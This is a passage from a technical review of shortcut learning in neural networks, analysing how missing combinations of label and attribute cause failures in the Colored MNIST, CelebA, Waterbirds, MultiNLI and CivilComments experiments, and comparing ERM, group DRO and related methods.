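In their simplest demonstration, two classes of points form interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. The researchers then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, with a gap of 0.1. The network then learned an almost straight boundary that used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual forms of regularisation, such as weight decay and dropout, did not restore the curved boundary.

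The main experiment used a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matched the label in 90% of one half of the training data, 80% of the other half, and only 10% of the test data. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which stops the model from becoming very confident from colour alone. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. On coloured images with no digit in them, the penalised network did as badly as the ordinary one, so it had still learned colour but had learned shape as well.

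This experiment does not cleanly test starvation. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour matched it about 85% of the time in training. Ordinary training could therefore favour colour simply because it predicted the training labels better. The researchers also tuned all the methods on the test environment.

With one missing group, starvation should be only partial. The network quickly learns to classify the purple twos by colour, and they then stop contributing to the learning of shape. The green digits keep contributing until the network has learned shape. As a result, there is little pressure for the network to let shape override the colour purple.

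### Simplicity bias

Training may also settle on the attribute because networks tend to use whichever cue allows the simplest boundary between classes. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a cue is by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that cue alone. A cue that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate along the cue in five bands, it needs four.

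When networks of several designs were trained on data with one simple cue and many complex ones, each of which perfectly predicted the label, they used only the simple cue. Randomising the complex cues had no effect on their predictions, while randomising the simple cue reduced their accuracy to chance. The same happened with images made by stacking an MNIST digit on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

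They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, in which the weights on the complex cue hardly move from their starting values. The result holds even if the simple cue separates the classes by a much smaller distance.

Networks can rely on a simple cue even when complex cues are more accurate. In another test, the simple cue could reach only 95% accuracy, while each complex cue was perfect. The networks still used the simple cue alone and scored about 95% on test data. Without that cue, they learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

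In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which cues networks use when all are equally predictive. Their pictures showed simple objects that varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation. In training, all four properties changed together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. They then tested the networks on every combination. All three network designs relied on colour far more than on any other property. In two of the designs, accuracy on each of the other properties was 33.3%, which is what a network that uses only colour would score with three labels. Such a network is right about shape only when colour and shape correspond to the same label, so its accuracy for shape is zero on the combinations of colour and shape missing from training.

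The researchers measured each cue's complexity by finding the smallest network that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. The third design, a residual network, relied on the cues in the same order, colour most and orientation least. On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age.

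Scimeca and colleagues argue that the preference arises because far more settings of the weights give a simple function than a complex one. To test this, they took networks that already used a particular cue, changed their weights by increasing amounts, and trained them again from there. Networks that used colour kept using it even after large changes, while those that used shape, scale or orientation gradually switched to colour.

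These studies are strong evidence about complete correlation but weaker evidence about a single missing group. In the balanced digit example, the best rule that uses colour alone is right only 75% of the time in training, so the simplest cue is not enough. Nagarajan and colleagues object that accounts based on simplicity typically assume an attribute that predicts the label perfectly and a core feature that is harder to learn. In their own examples, training fails even though neither condition holds. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature, and they supply a rigorous one for networks with one hidden layer.

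### An error formula for two unseen groups

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derived a formula for how bad the failure should be under complete correlation, with two groups present in training and two missing. The formula applies to the last layer of a network, which applies a linear rule with weights $\beta$ to the representation of each input. It assumes that the representations in each of the four groups follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all groups.

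Let $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ be the difference between the centres of the two classes at a fixed attribute value, and $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ the difference between the centres of the two attribute values within a class. The core term and the spurious term are

$$C = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}, \qquad S = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}$$

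$C$ is the gap between the average scores of the two classes when the attribute stays the same, in standard deviations of the score. $S$ is the gap between the average scores of the two attribute values when the class stays the same. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the errors are

$$E_{\text{seen}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{S + C}{2}\right), \qquad E_{\text{unseen}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S - C}{2}\right)$$

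The attribute and the core feature support the same answer in the seen groups, so their terms add up, but they support opposite answers in the unseen groups. If $S$ is positive, the unseen groups have the highest error, which exceeds 50% exactly when the spurious term is larger than the core term.

Park and colleagues also showed that ERM sets $\beta$ proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\Delta_{\text{core}} + \Delta_{\text{spur}})$, so it weights both cues according to how well they separate the seen groups. For a numerical example, suppose that the two differences are at right angles, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the class centres are 4 apart:

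| Distance between attribute centres | Error on seen groups | Error on unseen groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 92% |

A rule that used only the core direction would have an error of 2.3% on all four groups. So a partial drop and a near-total collapse in accuracy can come from the same mechanism, with only the strength of the attribute changed. Measuring error on the seen groups doesn't reveal the problem, since that error falls as the error on the unseen groups rises. However, the formula takes the representation as given and doesn't explain why a network would place the attribute values far apart.

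### What deep networks add

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it. They generated data with two cues, varied both properties, and compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier. Linear models were nearly unbiased. Networks with nonlinear units relied too much on the more available cue, and adding layers made this worse. When the difference in availability was large enough, these networks relied more on the more available cue even though it was less predictive.

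Making a cue larger in the image was enough to make it more available. When a standard image network had to classify pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, it favoured the larger object, even when that object was the less reliable guide. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background. In terms of the linear example, $k$ depends on how much of the image the attribute fills and how vivid it is.

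Hermann and colleagues support the experiments with a proof for very wide two-layer networks. With linear units, availability does not affect which cue the network relies on. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the network always favours the more available of two equally predictive cues. But the proof uses an approximation of the ReLU network, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure. The proof establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

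### Where the theories disagree

The claim that linear models are unbiased seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model relied heavily on the attribute. The proof by Hermann and colleagues assumes that examples of the same class vary little, whereas Puli and colleagues had hundreds of noisy inputs and a limited sample. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the assumption of small variation is risky for real data. They studied linear networks trained with squared error on several clusters of examples whose centres are at right angles. For a cluster with a share $\pi$ of the data and a centre at distance $m$ from the origin, the trained weight in its direction has size

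$$\frac{\pi m}{\bar{\sigma}^2 + \pi m^2}$$

where $\bar{\sigma}^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take $m = 1$ and compare a cluster containing 45% of the data with one containing 5%. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05. At a variance of 0.01 they are 0.98 and 0.83, and with no variance they are equal. Cluster size therefore matters after training only if the data are noisy. During training, directions associated with larger clusters are also learned faster.

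Researchers disagree more directly about whether training settles on the attribute because it pursues large margins. Puli and colleagues think so and recommend losses that push all margins towards the same value. In their linear task, a classifier with equal margins on every training example uses only the core feature. Lim and colleagues show that in their setting the attribute can still dominate when the loss limits the margins, so they conclude that margins are not the only major cause. The tidy digit example can't be used to settle the disagreement, because its maximum-margin classifier already gives all three training groups a margin of exactly 1.

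The networks of Shah and colleagues seem to fit neither account, since they learned a small margin when a larger one was available. Pezeshki and colleagues explain how this could happen. The results on maximum margins concern distances in the network's hidden representation, and a margin can be large there but small in the space of input images.

The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to train for longer. In the tidy linear example, more training eventually corrects every purple four. In the noisy linear task of Puli and colleagues, the training loss fell to about $10^{-9}$, but the model was still doing worse than chance on the test set after 50,000 passes through the data.

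## Digits and faces with one group removed

Kehrenberg and colleagues tested how real networks treat purple fours by training them on the digits of the running example. They then trained networks on photographs of faces from which they had removed one combination of gender and expression.

### Twos and fours without the purple fours

For the digit experiment, Kehrenberg and colleagues took the twos and fours from MNIST and coloured each image green or purple at random. They removed every purple four from the training set. They also removed 70% of the green twos, to imitate the imbalance of real data. To compensate, they sampled the training images so that half the draws were fours, a quarter green twos and a quarter purple twos. Each green two therefore came up about three times as often as each purple two.

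The classifier was a small convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. It had four stages, each halving the width and height of the image, and then one layer that produced the answer. Training lasted 60 passes through the data, and the results cover 30 repeats.

The comparison included three standard methods: ERM, group DRO and LfF. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever training group has the highest loss. LfF, introduced in *Learning from Failure* (2020) by Nam, Cha and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. The first network's loss gives extra weight to examples it already predicts well, which deliberately biases it towards whichever cue it learns first. The second gives extra weight to examples that the first predicts poorly. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023), which builds on LfF, points out that the method assumes a misleading cue does harm only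 if it is easier to learn than the real one.

The weight of an example is

$$w = \frac{\log p_b}{\log p_b + \log p_d}$$

where $p_b$ is the probability that the biased network gives to the correct label and $p_d$ is the probability from the other network. Suppose the biased network has learned that green means four, and gives a green two only a 10% chance of being a two, while the other network gives it 50%. The weight is 0.77. A purple two, with probabilities of 99% and 90%, has a weight of 0.09. So LfF should push the network to study green twos, and these do teach it that green digits can be twos. But there is no purple four in the training set for it to give weight to.

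All three methods scored practically the same. The table compares their results with the scores three simple rules would get. Two of the rules classify every green digit correctly by its shape and differ only in how they classify purple digits. The rule in the last column ignores shape and labels every purple digit a two and every green digit a four.

| | ERM | Group DRO | LfF | Rule: purple means "two" | Rule: coin toss for purple | Rule: colour alone |
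|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Worst-attribute accuracy | 0.511 | 0.512 | 0.511 | 0.512 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| True-positive ratio | 0.0 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True-negative ratio | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The scores of the rules follow from the number of twos and fours in the MNIST test set. There are 1,032 twos and 982 fours, according to the counts in *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (2017). Kehrenberg and colleagues list no reductions for their test set, so about half of each digit should be purple. A model that calls every purple digit a two is then right about

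$$\frac{1032}{1032 + 982} = 0.512$$

of the purple digits. If it is perfect on green ones, its average accuracy is $(1 + 0.512)/2 = 0.756$. The measured average is a thousandth lower, and the true-negative ratio explains why. At 0.994, it suggests that the networks misread about 0.6% of the green twos, which takes the expected average down to 0.755.

This rule and a coin toss differ in accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the ratios are needed to tell them apart. A coin toss would find half of the purple fours and mislabel half of the purple twos, which would put both ratios at about 0.5. The true-negative ratio also rules out a model that uses only colour, because such a model would get every green two wrong. So the networks had learned shape and used it to classify green digits, but not purple ones.

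The true-positive ratio shows the collapse. Recall on green fours was close to 100%, so the ratio nearly equals recall on purple fours. Each test contained roughly 490 purple fours, and the ERM networks recognised practically none of them in any of the 30 runs. For group DRO, the mean ratio was 0.001 with a spread of 0.005. One run that found about 3% of the purple fours and 29 that found none would produce those numbers.

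Even the variation between runs looks like what a fixed rule would produce. For all three methods, average accuracy had a spread of 0.009 and worst-attribute accuracy a spread of 0.012. If each run recolours the digits at random, the share of twos among the purple test digits varies with a standard deviation of about 0.011, and the average accuracy of the rule "purple means two" with one of about 0.008. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the colouring alone could account for nearly all of them.

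The caption above the paper's table of digit results describes two groups as missing, but the text, the figure with the same results and the list of training proportions all have only purple fours missing. The numbers agree with the text, because if green twos had also been missing, colour would have determined the label completely, and one would expect a true-negative ratio far below the reported 0.994. The caption may be left over from the 2022 version, which included a variant with two groups missing.

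### More colours, and no purple at all

That variant appears only in the 2022 version, where Kehrenberg and colleagues removed all purple digits, both twos and fours, and trained on green ones. This is a missing attribute value, so there was no colour shortcut to learn, and group DRO, which they set up to compare colours, had only one colour to work with. The standard methods still had a clearly lower median worst-attribute accuracy than the paper's proposed repair, so an unfamiliar colour apparently lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. The size of the drop is hard to say because they published these results as box plots without a table of values.

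Another experiment used three digits in three colours, with four of the nine combinations missing: green twos, blue twos, blue fours and green sixes. All the remaining green digits are fours and all the remaining blue digits are sixes, while the third colour still has all three digits. A network that behaved as in the two-digit experiment would call every green digit a four and every blue digit a six, and would use shape only for the third colour. On the MNIST test digits, it would score about 55% on average and about 32% on blue digits. These results are also available only as plots, so they can't confirm the pattern as precisely as the two-digit experiment.

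### A different data set with the same name

Results for "Colored MNIST" often come from a different data set, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Pezeshki and colleagues used that data set in their work on gradient starvation. Kehrenberg and colleagues (2022) cite Arjovsky and colleagues for the name but build their data differently.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the coloured digits, the label records whether a digit is in the range 0–4 or 5–9, and a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour often, but not always, matches the label, so no group is missing. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reuses the data, and by the rates it gives, about 9,000 of the 60,000 training images have the unusual colour for their label. A training method could give those images more weight.

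The wrong labels also make shape, the core feature, less predictive. In training, the odds that colour matches the label are about 5.7 to 1, against 3 to 1 for shape, so the best possible classifier for the training data follows colour whenever the two disagree.

A network that fails on this data set has learned the feature that better predicts the label in training, and the test reverses that feature's relationship with the label. By contrast, when purple fours are missing, the labels are clean and shape predicts them almost perfectly, so the network could have learned a rule that fit the training data almost perfectly and worked on all four groups.

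### Smiling faces with one group removed

The second experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Kehrenberg and colleagues trained networks to tell smiling faces from non-smiling ones, with gender as the attribute. They removed each of the four groups in turn, which left between 55,500 and 67,474 training images, and repeated each version five times. They used the same kind of network as before, but added a fifth stage because the images were larger.

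In the table, the rate ratio is the true-positive ratio when a smiling group is missing and the true-negative ratio when a non-smiling group is missing. The last column shows how accurate a rule like the one the digit networks followed is on the affected gender. For instance, when smiling women are missing, the rule labels every woman non-smiling.

| Missing group | ERM: average | ERM: worst attribute | ERM: rate ratio | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst attribute | Group DRO: rate ratio | Rule: one answer for that gender |
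|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 0.824 | 0.771 | 0.67 | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Smiling men | 0.857 | 0.780 | 0.51 | 0.880 | 0.828 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Non-smiling women | 0.802 | 0.732 | 0.47 | 0.847 | 0.808 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Non-smiling men | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.53 | 0.849 | 0.754 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

ERM scored well above the rule in all four cases, so it did not predict from gender alone. But the damage was still large and concentrated on the missing group. The ratios for the other label, which both genders had in training, were between 0.88 and 0.93. Kehrenberg and colleagues also trained a group DRO model with labels for all four groups. Its worst-attribute accuracy was between 0.908 and 0.917, which was 13 to 22 points higher than ERM's with a group missing. Some of that difference may come from the additional images the group DRO model received, or from the change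 of method.

Group DRO's results on the faces were quite different from those on the digits. It raised worst-attribute accuracy by 5 to 8 points in every version, more than the variation between runs, even though it had no examples of the missing group either.

### Recall on the missing faces

The paper gives no recall for the missing groups, but its figures allow an estimate. The main uncertainty is the make-up of the test set. A separate set of 81,040 photographs, which served as the deployment set, contains all four groups in their natural proportions:

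| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smiling** | 21,718 | 20,231 |
| **Smiling** | 25,603 | 13,488 |

Assume that the test set has similar proportions, so that smiling women are 54.1% of all women. When they are the missing group, accuracy on women is

$$0.771 = 0.459 \times \text{recall}_{\text{non-smiling women}} + 0.541 \times \text{recall}_{\text{smiling women}}$$

Even if the networks classified every non-smiling woman correctly, they must have recognised at least $(0.771 - 0.459)/0.541 = 58\%$ of the smiling women. Recall on smiling women was also at most 67%, because it was 0.67 times recall on smiling men, which cannot exceed 100%. The average accuracy and the other ratio narrow this range to a best guess of about 59%.

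The same calculation gives the following estimates for the other groups. None of these numbers appears in the paper.

| Missing group | ERM: limits | ERM: estimated recall | Group DRO: limits | Group DRO: estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | 58–67% | 59% | 72–84% | 73% |
| Smiling men | 45–51% | 48% | 57–66% | 60% |
| Non-smiling women | 42–47% | 43% | 58–66% | 61% |
| Non-smiling men | 48–53% | 49% | 59–67% | 62% |

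The recall estimate could be off by about five points because of variation between runs and the assumption about the test set. That is small compared with the gap between this recall and that of the digit networks, which was practically zero. The difference in average accuracy is much smaller. It was 0.802 with non-smiling women removed from training, less than five points above the digit networks' 0.755.

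In the version without smiling women, the ERM networks called 59% of smiling women smiling and only about 2% of non-smiling women, by the same estimates, so the recall near 50% did not come from guessing. The networks could still detect a smile on a woman's face, but they required stronger evidence of it than on a man's. On purple digits, by contrast, the networks gave the same answer for twos and fours. The purple fours may still have had slightly higher "four" scores than the purple twos, though never high enough to change the answer, and the published figures can't show whether they did.

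### Why the digits collapsed completely and the faces did not

We can compare both results on one scale by assuming that within each group the network's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, as in the formula by Park and colleagues. When smiling women were missing, estimated recall was about 89% on smiling men and 59% on smiling women, as would happen if being a woman lowered the score for "smiling" by about one standard deviation. In the other three versions, the shift against the missing group is about one and a half standard deviations. For the digits, recall was above 99% on green fours and below 1% on purple ones, which implies a shift of at least four and a half standard deviations.

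So the two outcomes could come from one mechanism at different strengths. The normal model describes the difference but doesn't explain why purple moved the score so much further than gender did.

**Correlation in the training data.** Colour was not consistently a better predictor of the label in training than gender was. The usual correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no properties is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. In the balanced draws used to train the digit networks, the correlation between colour and digit was 0.58. In the face data, the correlation between gender and smiling was 0.46 without smiling women, 0.51 without smiling men, 0.63 without non-smiling women and 0.40 without non-smiling men, so the digits fall within the range for faces. Without non-smiling women, gender was a slightly better predictor than colour was, and the networks still recognised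 about 43% of the missing group.

Correlation may explain some of the variation in recall among the versions of the face data, since the version with the strongest correlation had the lowest estimated recall. But removing non-smiling men produced the weakest correlation, and recall for them was still only about 49%.

**Reward from the training objective.** ERM gains more from the wrong rule when the core feature is unreliable, as in the example with untidy handwriting. This would predict a larger collapse for faces than for digits, but the collapse was smaller for faces. Smiles are the harder cue, and even the comparison models with labels for all four groups got about 8% of faces wrong. In the version without smiling women, a network that could recognise women perfectly would reduce its training error by about three percentage points if it called all of them non-smiling. The digit networks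 misread well under 1% of green digits, so the corresponding rule could reduce their training error by no more than about a third of a point.

The reward helps explain why group DRO worked on faces and not on digits. With no smiling women in the training data, a bias towards "non-smiling" for women lowers the loss on non-smiling women, and so lowers the average loss that ERM minimizes. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss on the worst training group. That was probably smiling men, on whom ERM had the lowest estimated recall of the three groups it had seen, and a rule about women does not reduce their loss. On tidy digits, either rule can bring the training loss close to zero, and then ERM and group DRO no longer favour different rules. Confirming this account would require the training losses for each group.

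**Ease of learning the attribute.** This explanation fits best. Every pixel of a purple digit's strokes is purple, so a network can detect the colour from a tiny patch without knowing the digit's shape. Recognising gender in a photograph depends on cues such as hair, bone structure and make-up, and no single cue separates all women from all men. It may be no easier than recognising a smile. Scimeca and colleagues found colour much easier to learn than shape, though they didn't compare gender with smiling.

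*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) provides more direct support. Its chest X-rays came from different sources, and the source was correlated with whether the patient had pneumonia. A network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned to rely on the source, but when the researchers trained it to identify the source instead, it showed almost no sign of relying on pneumonia. The data and the correlation were the same both times, so they can't explain the asymmetry, but a difference in how easy the two cues are to learn can. However, the data set included images in which source and diagnosis conflicted, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a group is missing.

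The digit and face experiments differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion. The digits' colours are exact by construction, but people labelled the faces. If they recorded a few smiling women as men, the network did see some of the group that was meant to be missing. The digit training set had at most about 6,800 images, while the smallest face set had 55,500. Both experiments used batches of 256 and 60 passes, so the weights were updated about 1,600 times for the digits and at least 13,000 times for the faces. Longer training helps in the tidy linear model but not in the noisy task of Puli and colleagues, so it is unclear whether training the digit networks eight times as long would have corrected any of their errors on purple fours.

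A cleaner comparison would keep the faces and change only the attribute, for example by tinting every photograph of a woman purple and removing the smiling women from the training set. If a partial collapse becomes total because colour is easy to detect, recall on smiling women should fall from about 59% to nearly zero.

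## Group-deletion tests on other data sets

The networks in the digit and face experiments were small and started from random weights. Mahajan and colleagues tested group deletion on five other benchmarks using pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and trained every layer further on the new task. They deleted each group in turn from all the data except the test set, trained three networks each time, and averaged the results.

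- **Waterbirds:** the birds pasted onto land or water again, with the kind of bird as the label.
- **CelebA:** the celebrity photographs again, but with blond hair as the label and gender as the attribute.
- **MetaShift:** cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors.
- **MultiNLI:** pairs of sentences. The label records whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and the attribute is the presence of negation words.
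- **CivilComments:** online comments, toxic or not. The attribute is which of eight demographic identities a comment mentions, which makes 16 groups.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with the full data and with one group deleted.

| Data set | ERM average: full | ERM average: deleted | ERM worst group: full | ERM worst group: deleted | Group DRO average: full | Group DRO average: deleted | Group DRO worst group: full | Group DRO worst group: deleted |
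|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.3 | 77.9 | 62.3 | 43.0 | 91.7 | 77.9 | 87.3 | 42.3 |
| CelebA | 95.7 | 85.8 | 52.0 | 39.0 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 67.8 |
| MetaShift | 90.0 | 85.7 | 63.0 | 60.5 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 80.7 | 63.8 |
| MultiNLI | 81.7 | 68.4 | 68.0 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 70.4 | 57.0 | 34.3 |
| CivilComments | 80.3 | 80.4 | 61.0 | 55.9 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 61.6 |

ERM's worst-group accuracy fell on all five data sets, by between 2.5 points on MetaShift and 60 on MultiNLI. The MetaShift drop is too small to mean much. Yang and colleagues measured 82.1% there with the full data, 19 points above the figure in the table, so differences in training and model selection can change this accuracy far more than the deletion did.

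When every group was present, group DRO performed much better than ERM on the three image data sets. After group deletion, that lead disappeared on Waterbirds and mostly disappeared on MetaShift, but remained large on CelebA.

### Missing combinations and nearly missing labels

The averages combine two kinds of failure, but the Waterbirds results can be used to separate them. For each deletion, Mahajan and colleagues report average accuracy, worst-group accuracy, and balanced accuracy, which counts all four groups equally. About 78% of the test images show landbirds, and each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Average and balanced accuracy together therefore determine the mean recall for each kind of bird, and worst-group accuracy then separates the two backgrounds. The last two columns below are estimates calculated this way and could be off by a few points.

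| Deleted group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Recall on the deleted group | Recall on the same birds, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 74.0 | 67.0 | about 67 | about 68 |
| Landbirds on water | 67.3 | 28.0 | 28 | nearly 100 |
| Waterbirds on land | 84.0 | 38.3 | 38 | about 96 |
| Waterbirds on water | 86.3 | 38.7 | about 39 | about 39 |

The middle two rows show the failure this kind of test is meant to detect. The network recognised almost every landbird on land but only 28% of those on water. In the last row, deleting the waterbirds on water leaves just 56 waterbirds in the training set, and the network missed most waterbirds whatever the background. The problem there was a shortage of one label, which would have arisen even without a second attribute. The first row shows a milder version of the same problem, since landbirds on land make up 3,498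 of the 4,795 training images.

On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy ranged from 4.0% to 86.7% depending on the deletion:

| Deleted group | ERM: average | ERM: worst group | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 68.7 | 37.7 | 75.0 |
| Non-blond men | 91.3 | 86.7 | 72.7 |
| Blond women | 87.0 | 4.0 | 71.7 |
| Blond men | 96.0 | 27.7 | 51.7 |

Deleting the blond women did the most damage. It made blond hair rare, leaving only 1,387 examples, all of them men. ERM's average accuracy of 87.0% is about what a classifier would score by calling everyone non-blond. The balanced accuracy implies that ERM still recognised roughly a third of blond men, compared with 4% of blond women, so the shortage of blond examples and the missing combination probably both contributed to its errors. Group DRO can counter the shortage by giving the blond men more weight, and its worst-group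 accuracy was 71.7%.

When the non-blond men were deleted from the training set, ERM still classified at least 86.7% of every group correctly, including the non-blond men it had never seen, even though every remaining man was blond. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than the 52.0% it reached with the full data. One reason may be that the rule "men are blond" could lower the training loss on only 1,387 images, a tiny part of the data. Deleting the blond men instead rewards the rule "men are not blond" on tens of thousands of images, and worst-group accuracy was then 27.7%. Group DRO's results fit this explanation. It gives small groups more weight, which makes "men are blond" more rewarding, and it did 14 points worse than ERM when the non-blond men were missing.

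Deleting indoor cats from MetaShift also raised ERM's worst-group accuracy, from 63.0% to 80.3%. If most of the cats in the data are indoors, the deletion removed much of the correlation between animal and surroundings. Deleting outdoor cats or indoor dogs did the most harm, lowering worst-group accuracy to 49.0% and 48.3% respectively.

### The collapse on MultiNLI

The six MultiNLI deletions split into two sets of three. ERM's worst-group accuracy was between 0.0% and 0.7% when the deleted sentence pairs had one value of the attribute, and between 14.0% and 20.0% when they had the other. The first three deletions also cut average accuracy from 81.7% to around 60%, so those groups must be large. They are almost certainly the pairs without negation words. (The six results average 8.7%, slightly more than the 7.5% in the paper's main table.)

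In the first three cases, only one group failed. Balanced accuracy was between 66.7% and 68.3%, so the other five groups averaged 80% to 82%, about the same as when no group was deleted. Average accuracy fell so much that the failed group must have been a large one, most likely the deleted group.

Mahajan and colleagues don't explain why the collapse was so complete, but the group sizes may explain it. The largest group has 67,376 of the 206,175 training pairs, according to Yang and colleagues. If the three labels are equally common, each has about 68,700 pairs, so this group contains 98% of the pairs with its label. Deleting it leaves that label with perhaps 1,500 examples, about 1% of the remaining data, all of which contain negation. Training then discourages the network from giving the label to sentence pairs without negation, both because the label is rare and because it never occurs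 in such pairs.

Group DRO helps separate these two reasons because it can give the few remaining examples as much weight as necessary. Its worst-group accuracy was still between 0.0% and 1.7% after these three deletions, which suggests that the missing combination alone was enough to cause the collapse. When the deleted pairs did contain negation, group DRO scored 57.3% to 74.0%, compared with 14.0% to 20.0% for ERM. In those cases, every label still had plenty of examples, and group DRO could put more weight on the rare pairs in which negation was misleading. A firmer explanation would require each group's recall under each method.

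On CivilComments, 12 of the 16 deletions left ERM's worst-group accuracy between 58.3% and 65.3%, about the same as with the full data. The other four reduced it to between 36.3% and 40.0%. All four removed comments with the same label, and if the paper numbers the identities in the order it lists them, those comments mentioned LGBTQ people, Muslims, Black people or white people.

The paper calls that label "toxic", but this may be a mistake. Deleting groups with the other label tended to raise average accuracy by a point or two, as one would expect if the other label were the rarer one, and toxic comments are rarer than non-toxic ones. If the paper did swap the labels, the harmful deletions removed the non-toxic comments about these four identities, and the network learned to treat a mention of the identity as a sign of toxicity.

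### Averages and model selection

Averaging over deletions gives each group equal weight, although small groups are more likely than large ones to be missing from real data. A collection of bird photographs, for example, is unlikely to lack landbirds on land. Deleting only the smallest group gives ERM a worst-group accuracy of 38.3% on Waterbirds and 27.7% on CelebA, both below the averages in the first table.

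Worst-group accuracy also doesn't identify which group failed, and it can't fall further if a group has already failed completely. Mahajan and colleagues made a version of CelebA with 32 groups by adding glasses, hats and earrings as attributes. With a group deleted, ERM's average accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.9%. Its worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with nothing deleted, so the deletions seem harmless on this measure.

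The validation set matters because the researchers tried five random combinations of training settings for each method and kept the one with the best balanced accuracy on validation data. The group was missing from those data too, so the results show what a developer unaware of the gap could expect, but not whether a rejected setting would have worked better on the missing group. The results with the full data used a complete validation set, so part of each drop could come from worse model selection rather than worse training. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider choosing a model without examples of the missing group a hard problem in itself.

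### A survey of 20 training methods

Before these deletion tests, Yang and colleagues ran a broader survey, training more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. In their main comparison, the methods had no attribute labels for training or validation, so those designed to balance groups balanced the classes instead.

Several methods improved worst-group accuracy where the attribute was correlated with the label or where some labels were rare, but none improved it consistently where the test set contained groups absent from training. To examine this, the researchers divided each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, and balanced the training data for one part at a time. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on data sets with a misleading correlation and by 11.9 points on those with rare labels.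 On data sets with unseen groups, balancing the data for either part lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points.

This result agrees with the mathematical argument that reweighting can't supply information about an absent group. But it is an average over three data sets, and of these only NICO++ clearly has missing combinations.

On NICO++, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.0%. Only two of the 16 other methods in the main comparison scored higher, at 35.6% and 38.0%, and the 38.0% result varied by 3.8 points between runs. Mahajan and colleagues measured 35.3% for ERM, whether or not the validation set contained the 23 combinations missing from training.

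NICO++ is nevertheless weak evidence about missing groups, because the worst of the 360 groups may not be one of the 23 missing ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues ran a control on their own version of the data. Ordinary ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 44%, compared with 46% for ERM trained with extra labelled images from every group, a difference well within the variation between runs. If missing combinations had been the main cause of the low score, the extra images should have helped much more. Some groups may be hard to classify, and the test set has only about 50 images per group, which makes the lowest score noisy.

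Yang and colleagues found that, across their models, worst-case precision fell as worst-group accuracy rose. A hypothetical screening test shows how this can happen. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that the ill and the healthy are the two groups. With a strict cut-off, the test finds 50 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 18 healthy ones, so its precision is 50/68, or 74%, and its worst-group accuracy is 50%. With a looser cut-off, it finds 85 and wrongly flags 135, so precision falls to 39% while worst-group accuracy rises to 85%.

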